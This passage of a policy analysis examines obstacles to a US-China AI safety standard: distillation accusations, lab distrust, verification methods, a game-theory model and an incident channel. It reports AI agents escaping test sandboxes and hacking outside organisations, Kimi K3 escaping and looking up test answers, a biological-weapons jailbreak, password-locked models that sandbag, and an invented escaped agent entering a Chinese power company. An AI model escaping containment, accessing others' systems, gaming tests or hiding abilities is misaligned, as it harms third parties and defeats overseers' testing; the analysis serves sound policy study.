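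The evaluator would also take a personal risk. China's state secrets law covers science and technology, and the revised counter-espionage law of 2023 extends to documents and data concerning national security, a category officials can interpret broadly. If the evaluator found that a DeepSeek model could attack a power grid, an official might declare the finding secret, and publishing it could then be a crime. Foreign companies remember that in 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five local employees.

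A Chinese institute could avoid most of these problems by running an agreed test at DeepSeek and sending only an approved score abroad. The American side would then have to trust a tester it had not chosen and a result it could not check, unless DeepSeek had also published the model.

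## Why the labs distrust each other

To accept a test score from a Chinese institute, an American lab would have to trust both the institute and the lab it had tested, and it would probably trust neither now. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of secretly copying their models. The Chinese government replies that the Americans want to outlaw an ordinary practice. Models from both countries have misbehaved in tests this year. Each side also suspects the other's labs of serving their government.

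### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once.

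| Lab | Exchanges alleged | What the lab allegedly wanted | Specific evidence claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Timing that matched the company's public product plans |

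Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It relied on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. When it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half the suspect traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any heavy user might switch to a better model. Account data that led to named employees would be much stronger, but Anthropic described that data without publishing it, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding the data, since publishing the logs could expose other customers and show future offenders what to hide.

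The companies have said very little in reply. CNN asked all three for comment, but its story quotes no answer from any of them (Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). This is not an admission, but the most specific claims remain unanswered. DeepSeek could at least say whether its researchers opened those accounts.

Anthropic went further and claimed that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its own figures support this better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges were less than one per cent of the total. That many well-chosen answers could help with a particular skill, since in 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, mostly from its own R1 model, to teach reasoning to several much smaller models. But they could hardly account for a whole frontier model. Anthropic also used the claim to defend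 export controls, which it has long supported, and that is a reason to measure how much the copied answers helped.

American officials have since repeated the charge. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that he had shown no evidence, and some pointed to the technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), made the same charge against several Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Zhipu and StepFun.

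OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, nine days after proposing that the United States lead other countries in writing safety standards. It linked part of a copying campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

China's commerce ministry has answered more fully than the companies. It called the agencies' claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard. It had said in July that many American companies train on the outputs of Chinese models.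 AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports the same charge.

The charge of a double standard is weak against Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts, because an American start-up can download DeepSeek's R1 openly under a licence that expressly allows distillation. It is stronger if the complaint is about learning from others' work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

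According to the Trivium China Podcast, China now also argues that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice. A car maker, by comparison, may usually buy a rival's car, take it apart and learn from it. If AI labs could forbid every customer to learn from a model's answers, the first companies in the market could use contracts to keep newcomers out. That is a fair objection to a blanket ban, but it doesn't justify customers lying about who they are. A Chinese lab would answer that Anthropic refuses to sell to it at all.

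Lichtenberg (2026) placed the dispute within a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Drafters of a safety standard don't need to settle that debate. Anthropic argues that a copied model probably lacks the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without protection. Testers can check for safeguards directly by trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack, regardless of who trained it or how. But OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting the release of open models linked to unauthorised distillation (Business Standard, *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*). If a safety standard contained that restriction, Moonshot could reasonably say that its competitors had put a commercial claim into it.

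The dispute also makes joint testing harder. To detect distillation, Anthropic watches for huge numbers of similar requests about one narrow ability. A thorough safety evaluation looks much the same, because the tester gives the model hundreds of similar hacking tasks and repeats each one many times. If a Chinese institute ran such tests, Anthropic would have to decide whether it was evaluating Claude, copying it, or both.

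### American agents in other people's systems

The most serious publicly known incidents involve American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported in the summer of 2026 that models had escaped from test environments, and some then hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face (Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*). According to Business Standard, the companies had either not released these models or had deliberately lowered their safeguards for testing. It also traced the escapes to an outside evaluation company's mistakes in setting up the tests.

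Those details make the incidents less worrying for ordinary customers, but they do little to support the labs' claim that they can contain their strongest systems during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were running the kind of hacking test that they want a standard to require, and the test harmed people who had not agreed to take part. A sensible standard would therefore also specify how both labs and outside evaluators must isolate a model during testing.

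OpenAI probably now knows more than most about how agents escape containment, and a committee that refused to hear from its engineers would write a worse rule. But the company wrongly judged its own containment adequate, which is a strong reason not to let it certify its own safeguards. The Australian government also complained that OpenAI inadequately disclosed the intrusion into a health website. That complaint arguably damages OpenAI's standing as a drafter more than the intrusion itself, because any lab can have an accident, but a standard for incident reports depends on companies telling the victims promptly and fully.

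Anthropic's position is slightly different because it has proposed letting the government block its models and has begun to accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic's own incident supports that proposal, but it also weakens the company's warning that Chinese labs will spread dangerous capabilities without adequate protection, since Anthropic's protection failed too.

### Moonshot's models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did less harm when it got out of Frontier Security's sandbox during a test that used software from the British government's AI Security Institute. According to Business Standard, it got round an imperfect barrier, looked up the answers online and used them, but did not attack anyone else's systems. Frontier Security's head, Yaron Singer, regarded this as cheating on a test rather than a sophisticated break-in.

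The escape is still awkward for Moonshot, because the model was already public. Singer told Bloomberg that the missing guardrails make K3 "a very good hacking model". But in a British and American study, K3 scored 32.2 per cent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Both findings could be right, because a model may be willing to attempt an attack and still be bad at it. They would lead to different rules, however, since a standard based on completed hacking tasks would rate the American models as more dangerous, while one based on refusals might single out K3.

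In a more serious case, the British security company Mindgard got two Kimi models to explain how to make biological weapons in July, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, which drew on a BBC report. Moonshot did not reject the finding, but criticised Mindgard for going public. It opened an internal investigation and said it was discussing the matter with Mindgard. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that he had told Moonshot on 27 July and had withheld the important details of the method.

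The finding matters even if the models' instructions would not work, because it means that Moonshot's safeguards failed against a determined user. Anthropic also recently reported attempts to misuse one of its models for work that could support biological weapons, but it detected and disrupted them.

Moonshot then removed material related to hacking from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the parameters, a step that American critics of open-weight labs should take seriously. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Its failure rate was twice that of the similar version, but it still succeeded about four times in five and did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified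 the figures.

Moonshot also said it aimed not to publish a model that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is closer to a stopping rule than anything in the Chinese industry's 2024 commitments, but the limit depends on what other labs have built. If OpenAI released a model that was better at hacking, Moonshot could publish a more dangerous model than it can now and still meet that aim. An American drafting a standard would want a fixed limit, and Moonshot could reasonably ask OpenAI to accept the same one.

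### Blame without evidence

US officials have also tied Chinese AI to attacks for which no lab is clearly responsible. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a Chinese model had helped shut down refrigerators in about 150 French grocery shops. He gave no public technical evidence, and French authorities had just accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard of the attacks, according to Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*. Both claims could be true, because an Iranian hacker could have downloaded a Chinese model. Even then, the attacks would be a reason for stricter testing before open release, but little evidence that the developer had acted in bad faith.

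American officials also believe that hackers linked to China were probably behind recent breaches at US agencies, including the FBI and CIA. The attackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released to help organisations defend themselves, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. President Trump played down the breaches, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." The report does not link the breaches to any Chinese AI lab, but it will make American labs more nervous about letting Chinese engineers see their systems, whatever those engineers' intentions.

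November's talks between Trump and Xi Jinping also took place amid allegations of Chinese espionage. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China denies the allegations. No public evidence shows that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that the woman influenced Nvidia's decisions, according to Mollman's *Trump Open to Nvidia’s Huang Return, Doubts China ‘Spy’*. Four days after the meeting, Trump said the United States had no evidence against Huang, although inquiries were continuing (Stanciuc 2026, *‘A Great Patriot and National Treasure’*).

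### Can a Chinese lab refuse its government?

In its February post, Anthropic described some foreign labs as "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party". It did not show that this was true of DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and private companies in China make most of their own commercial decisions. But they may not be able to resist a direct order. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and a lab that wanted to refuse would have no independent court to protect it.

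Even companies much larger than Moonshot have little freedom to oppose the Chinese government. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Moonshot's founders surely remember this. American labs are therefore right to assume that Beijing could see anything they gave a Chinese lab in confidence, even if nobody at that lab wanted to pass it on.

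State control is also useful to anyone who wants an agreement. The Indian Express reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. If Beijing applied such controls to open-weight models, it could stop Moonshot from publishing one. A lab that cannot refuse its government is poorly placed to write neutral rules, but it will probably obey a safety standard that its government has adopted. It is unclear whether the government would enforce the standard when doing so hurt China's position.

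### Can a lab that serves the Pentagon be neutral?

American labs have more freedom than Chinese labs to refuse military demands. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic took the government to court. A Chinese lab such as DeepSeek seems very unlikely to sue the People's Liberation Army in a similar dispute.

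Anthropic's limit on surveillance would reassure a Chinese official less than an American, because it protected people in the United States and the company had been willing to help the American military and intelligence agencies in many other ways. Anthropic also warns that Chinese labs could pass copied capabilities to China's military. Beijing can say the same about Claude with more certainty, because Anthropic has openly sold it to the American military.

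The US government can also influence labs without a contract, as when it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Some in the British government feared that companies were going along with American protectionism. Anthropic may have had other reasons, and the state-backed Chinese newspaper that repeated the story had its own motives. But if British officials doubt Anthropic's independence, Chinese officials are unlikely to trust it more.

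Encryption standards have caused similar distrust, because intelligence agencies benefit from weak encryption. In 2006 the US standards institute NIST published a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon showed that it could contain a hidden weakness. Leaked documents later strengthened their suspicions, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. In 2018 ISO declined to adopt two encryption methods designed by the NSA, partly because experts from allied countries no longer trusted the agency.

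Yet the same American institute produced AES, the encryption standard that protects much of the world's internet traffic. NIST ran an open competition, published every candidate for cryptographers to attack, and chose a design by two Belgians. People trust AES because they could try to break it. An American lab with Pentagon contracts could write a good hacking test if Chinese engineers could run it themselves and dispute the results. The lab's choice of a limit would still be suspect, because no experiment can show that the limit should be 40 completed tasks rather than 50.

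### A two-lab example

Distrust can defeat an agreement even when both labs want it to work. To see how, take an illustrative case with invented numbers. One American and one Chinese lab agree to run the same tests and hold back any model that fails. Each can comply or defect, and neither knows in advance what the other will do. The table gives the benefit to the lab that is deciding:

| Its decision | If the other lab complies | If the other lab defects |
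|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 2 |

Both do best when both comply. A lab that complies alone gets nothing, because it loses customers to the defector and still lives with the danger from the defector's model. Let *p* be the chance that the other lab complies. The expected results are:

complying: 4*p*

defecting: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Complying is better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed two-thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to comply will defect, although it would prefer that both comply. The rival may reason in the same way. In this version, an unproven accusation can lead both labs to defect if it lowers each one's estimate that the other will comply from 70 per cent to 60.

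The outcome is worse if the gain from defecting is larger. Suppose a lab gets 5 by defecting while the other complies, perhaps because it wins several large customers during the other's pause. Defecting then brings 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from complying for any possible *p*. Each lab defects even if it completely trusts the other, and both end up with 2.

A penalty can make complying the better choice. If a lab loses 4 when it is caught defecting, and *q* is the chance of being caught, then against a lab that complies it can expect 5 − 4*q* from defecting and 4 from complying, so complying is better when *q* is above one in four. The penalty could be losing access to chips or to the European market, if a government was willing to withdraw that access.

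Detection also reduces the amount of trust that the labs need. When the penalty applies to every detected defector, complying is better if:

*p* > 2 − 4*q*

If the chance of detection is one in three, a lab should comply only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will comply too. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent, being 40 per cent sure is enough, and if it is above 50 per cent, the lab should comply whatever it expects its rival to do.

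False accusations, by contrast, weaken the incentive to comply. If honest labs face a 10 per cent chance of the same penalty, a lab whose rival complies expects a payoff of only 3.6 from complying itself. The chance of detecting a real defector must then exceed 35 per cent, instead of 25, for compliance to be the better choice. This is one reason the evidence behind a charge of cheating matters so much. Punishing companies over attributions nobody could check would give them less reason to comply.

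The model treats the labs as equals, which they are not. Suppose defecting while the other lab complies is worth 5 to the lab that is behind, because it could catch up, but only 3 to the leader. In the version without penalties, the lab that is behind will defect. The leader can predict this, so it will defect too, although it would have complied if it could trust the other lab to comply.

There are also more than two labs. If a lab gains from complying only when nine others comply too, and each of the nine is independently 95 per cent likely to do so, the chance that all nine comply is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. That is below the two-thirds needed in the first version. A real agreement might survive the defection of one small lab, but probably not that of OpenAI or Alibaba.

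The numbers also depend on the assumption that both labs see the same danger. Gao Wen, the Chinese scientist who put development first, would presumably expect less harm from unrestricted work than Amodei does. If a lab in the first version valued mutual defection at 3 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 75 per cent sure that its rival would comply before complying itself. Such a lab might defect without greed or hostility, but its rival would probably still take the defection as proof that the lab was never trustworthy.

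## How compliance could be checked, and what the two governments have agreed

In the two-lab example, a lab that expected to be caught had much less reason to cheat. A real standard would also depend on detection. Outsiders would want to know whether a lab ran a required test, reported the true score, declared its largest training runs, and actually paused when it said it had. Engineers can already check some of this among friendly countries. The American and Chinese governments have agreed only to talk about AI risks and warn each other when something goes wrong.

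### Checking a test score

Outsiders can most easily check which model the lab tested. Before the test, the lab runs the model's parameters through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes that fingerprint. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro could then confirm that they had the version Moonshot tested. A fingerprint of Claude would be less useful because customers never see the file. Anthropic could test one version and sell another, and outsiders couldn't tell without equipment in its data centres.

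To check the score, each side can run the same test and compare results, allowing for chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab reports success on 35 of 100 hacking tasks drawn from a large bank, and that an outside tester draws another 100. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 6.7 points, so a tester could get a score from about 22 to 48 per cent for an honest lab. With 1,000 tasks in each test, the range shrinks to about 31 to 39 per cent. A standard that set its limit at 40 per cent and used only 100 tasks would regularly lead to false accusations.

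Sharing a test also spoils its hidden questions, because engineers on both sides could then train their models on them. Each side could write half the questions and reveal a new portion each time, but neither country's security services would be keen to hand over a good set of hacking tasks.

A dishonest lab could train its model to do badly on tests. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training such a model on a few good examples of the task was often enough to bring the ability back. An outside tester therefore needs permission to retrain the model as well as prompt it. Open-weight developers let anyone do this, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grant permission.

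American labs already let some outside evaluators test models before release, and the evaluators learn a little about how the models were made. Labs can tolerate this when the evaluators come from CAISI or the British institute, but export and secrecy laws make it much harder to admit a rival country's institute. A neutral evaluator would help, but there are few candidates. Singapore has led joint tests, but it has also signed the Pax Silica declaration, which may weaken its claim to neutrality.

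*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes a design meant to reduce the need for trust. The lab and the auditor each load encrypted files into a sealed part of a processor. Neither can read the other's files, and the processor signs a statement recording which model was tested, which test was used, and the result. The prototype worked with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A few months later, academics showed that someone with physical access to current Intel and AMD servers could extract the signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A lab has physical access to its own servers, so it could forge the statement. To prevent this, the method needs more secure hardware or servers kept in a building that neither side controls.

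### Finding a large training run

Governments have already tried making labs report their training runs. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any run above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will.

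An inspector who knows how many chips a lab has can check whether its declaration is plausible:

operations ≈ chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A hundred thousand H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If a lab with those chips declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations for that period, about two-thirds of the computing is unaccounted for. Serving customers might well explain the rest, but to prove it the lab would have to disclose its customer traffic, which would reveal how the business is doing. Competitors would also learn from the declaration roughly how big the lab's next model will be and when to expect it.

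Satellite images and electricity records can help to find an undeclared data centre. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 AI chips draw well over 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. But neither method can show what the chips are computing.

Shavit (2023) proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* It works roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory.
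2. The lab keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the lab which declared run each fingerprint came from.
4. They repeat a small part of that run to see whether it produces the same result.

The inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If an undeclared run uses a share *f* of the chips and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

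1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a lab breaks the rules on a tenth of its chips, checking 30 chips gives a 96 per cent chance of catching it. If it breaks them on only one chip in a hundred, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to be 95 per cent sure of catching it. The method is therefore good at finding big violations, which matter most for frontier models.

The fourth step is the sensitive one because whoever repeats part of a training run learns how the lab trains its model. Nobody has run the whole scheme on a frontier lab's chips. Nvidia has built optional software that can estimate a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach a server, but the software doesn't show what the chip is doing.

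Chinese officials would also distrust a monitor that an American company had built into its chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese labs are also moving to Huawei's chips, and American officials would hardly trust a monitor designed by Huawei. A separate device that both sides designed and inspected would be easier to accept.

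### Checking a pause

An idle data centre is easy to recognise, but a lab that pauses training still uses its chips to serve customers. Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas answering customers requires less traffic between distant groups of chips. A sensor on the network cables could measure the volume of traffic without reading the data, and give some warning that pretraining had restarted.

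Reinforcement learning is harder to detect. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so most of the computing goes into generating answers. From outside, this looks much like serving a large number of customers. Reinforcement learning is also an important part of how labs now train agents, so a check that couldn't detect it would miss much of that training.

The standard would need to define "pause" before anyone could check whether a lab had paused. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model but remained free to run smaller experiments and improve existing models. Even a Chinese observer who could fully verify the delay might not know what other work Anthropic had done during it.

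Employees would often know whether their lab was complying. Some American states protect workers who report serious AI dangers, and the European Commission opened a confidential reporting tool for breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. In 2019 China's State Council called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations. But in each case employees mainly report within their own jurisdiction. A DeepSeek engineer who took evidence of a violation to CAISI would risk prosecution, and an OpenAI engineer who took it to a Chinese ministry would also be in serious trouble. For the other country to learn of a violation through these channels, the home government would have to pass on evidence against its own company.

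*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that countries could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to verification: one based on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people. A violator would then have to defeat several checks at once. The paper warns that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined attackers.

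| Method | What it checks | What it could leak | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides run a shared test | The reported score | Hidden questions | Allied institutes have done it |
| Outside evaluator | The test and the score | An unreleased model and testing methods | In use at American labs |
| Sealed test in a secure processor | The score | Little, if the hardware is sound | Prototype |
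| Declaration of computing use | Large training runs | Size and timing of the next model | In force in the European Union |
| Fingerprints saved by chips | Undeclared runs | The training recipe | On paper |
| Power and network sensors | A pause | Number of chips and level of demand | Sensors exist, but no AI agreement uses them |
| Whistleblowers | Any of these | Trade or state secrets | Legal protection in some places |

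### Testing together

American and Chinese government institutes do not appear to have published a joint safety test of any frontier model. CAISI, an American body, evaluated GLM-5.2, a published Chinese model, by itself. Scientists from both countries have signed joint statements about AI risk, but that takes much less cooperation than running the same test and explaining why the scores differ.

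The nearest precedent is a joint test by friendly governments. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its abilities in several languages. They reported that small differences in method affected the results. This happened even though the institutes trusted one another and were using a model that anyone could download. If CAISI and a Chinese institute got different scores, they should first check whether their software settings differed.

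China has institutions that could take part. Singer and colleagues name CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as members of China's safety network that have done substantial evaluation work, though they found the quality and nature of that work sometimes unclear. The Beijing academy has been on the US Entity List since 2025, so one of the other two would be a simpler partner.

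A modest first test could use one open-weight model from each country, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both institutes would run the same published hacking tasks on both models, finalize their scores before seeing the other's, and then exchange logs. Neither would need access to a lab. The test would not measure OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models, but it would show whether the two institutes could agree on a score.

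The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable with nuclear weapons, trying out methods of measuring each other's tests before either country had to rely on them. In 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American underground explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests in 1974 but didn't ratify it until 1990, partly because of arguments over measurement. AI is harder to measure than an explosion, and the experiment depended on better political relations as well as good instruments.

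### One channel with two names

The official talks between Washington and Beijing began with a narrower aim, a notification mechanism for certain national security incidents involving AI. The US government proposed it before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to The Indian Express. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed the proposal, and the two presidents announced the result after their summit.

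The two governments described the same outcome in slightly different terms. China's foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents, and promised another exchange by November in its fact sheet. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese ministry continued to use "AI".

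The difference mostly reflects which name Trump prefers, but it could matter in a reporting rule. If a criminal used an ordinary open-weight model to help shut down a hospital, an official who wanted to avoid reporting it could argue that the model, though clearly AI, wasn't super intelligence.

Bessent set out aims for November that went further than the September announcements. He said the two sides would work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems, VOA reported, citing Reuters. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he specified that the testing would happen before release and added the aim of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Of these aims, sharing test methods would come closest to a common standard. China's public summary did not mention any of these areas of work, according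 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The warning system was not yet working. VOA reported that three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two governments stressed different things in their accounts of what they agreed on AI.

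Xi urged Trump to cooperate with China on reducing the security risks of AI and keeping people in control of it, according to Xinhua's report in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's statement alone does not make this a joint commitment.

Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But the Straits Times quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to the launch of a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and either version would go further.

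VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement would be even harder to check than a training pause, because an inspector would have to see inside a weapons system and know whether the officer who approved its use had really considered the decision.

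Trump gave a third account on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could be a common safety standard, but they seem more likely to be another name for the incident channel and the military understanding, since neither government has published any draft.

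China's account of the meeting mentioned an "action plan" for stable relations in general, and the White House had not released its own account when CNA published its report that week. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange test methods in Shenzhen, but nothing public shows that they did. Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 3 December that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting there, and that the status of the dialogue and the notification mechanism was unclear. The presidents are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times.

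### Why a warning is easier to agree on than a standard

Warnings require much less agreement than a standard. To warn each other, China and the United States don't have to let anyone into a lab, delay a product, or agree on how good at hacking a model may be, and each can keep its own laws. Some warnings also serve the sender's own interests, because explaining an accident may stop the other government from treating it as an attack.

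Poe Zhao, an analyst and founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the most practical places to start were incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. The advantage of starting there is that neither government wants incidents, uncontrollable agents or such misuse. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

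Public statements about the channel do not specify who would staff it, what counts as an incident, or what either side should do after receiving a warning. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked AFP whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The type of incident affects who should be warned, since a central bank should hear first about a market crash, while a cybersecurity agency should hear about an intrusion.

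According to Kanchwala, Gong Ke proposed at the Hong Kong forum on 2 December that the two countries put the mechanism into practice by aligning their definitions of AI accidents and deciding which incidents they must report. Without a shared definition, an American official might report only escaped agents while a Chinese official expected to hear about AI-generated rumours too. A mandatory list would take away some of the officials' discretion, so they would be less tempted to delay reporting embarrassing incidents.

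Gong's reported remarks don't include a list. One possible rule would require a warning whenever an AI system acting outside its operator's authority gets into a power, health, financial or military system in the other country, whether or not it causes damage. Officials can usually confirm that a system got in sooner than they can confirm that it did harm. A broader rule that covered every blocked attempt would produce thousands of warnings, and the people receiving them would soon stop reading them.

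### An invented incident

Suppose an agent in training at an American lab escapes on a Friday evening in California, when it is already Saturday in China. Looking for more computing power, it gets into the office computers of an electricity company in Guangdong, without interrupting the power supply.

1. The company sees connections from American cloud servers. If it counts as critical infrastructure, Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give it one hour to report a serious incident.
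2. Officials in Beijing now know that someone in the United States has entered an electricity company's network. The connections look much as they would if an American intelligence agency had rented the same servers.
3. Six hours later, the lab notices and stops the agent. It looks for the systems the agent reached and finds the company's address.
4. The lab decides whom to tell. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the lab might have no duty to report this one to the state. If it did, it would normally have 15 days.
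5. Suppose the lab telephones CAISI anyway. CAISI has to pass the information to whichever department runs the channel, and somebody there has to decide whether it qualifies.
6. The American official sends Beijing the servers' addresses, the times the agent started and stopped, the passwords it obtained, and a list of what the lab doesn't yet know.
7. Chinese engineers compare this with the company's logs, change the passwords and confirm that the connections have ended.

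The long delay comes between the third and sixth steps, before any message goes through the channel. If the only link were a personal one between Bessent and He, the warning might have to wait until someone judged the matter serious enough to contact a Treasury secretary on a weekend. Staff on duty around the clock could send a first notice within an hour of the lab's call and correct it later. The lab would need a clear duty to make that call, which would require putting Gong's mandatory list into domestic law.

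Beijing might not believe the message, since "our agent escaped" would be a convenient excuse for real espionage. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times. The technical details help because Chinese engineers can check them, but those details prove only where the agent went. The lab's record of the agent's reasoning would be better evidence of an accident, but it might also reveal how the lab trains and monitors its agents.

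An incident involving a Chinese open-weight model would be harder to handle. If a criminal in a third country used a copy of Kimi to attack an American hospital, Moonshot might learn of it only from the news. Zhao pointed out that publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as providing a service under Chinese rules, so the regulator might also have no service provider to question. The Americans would then have the information, and the most useful warning would go from the US government to the Chinese government.

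### Reasons to expect little

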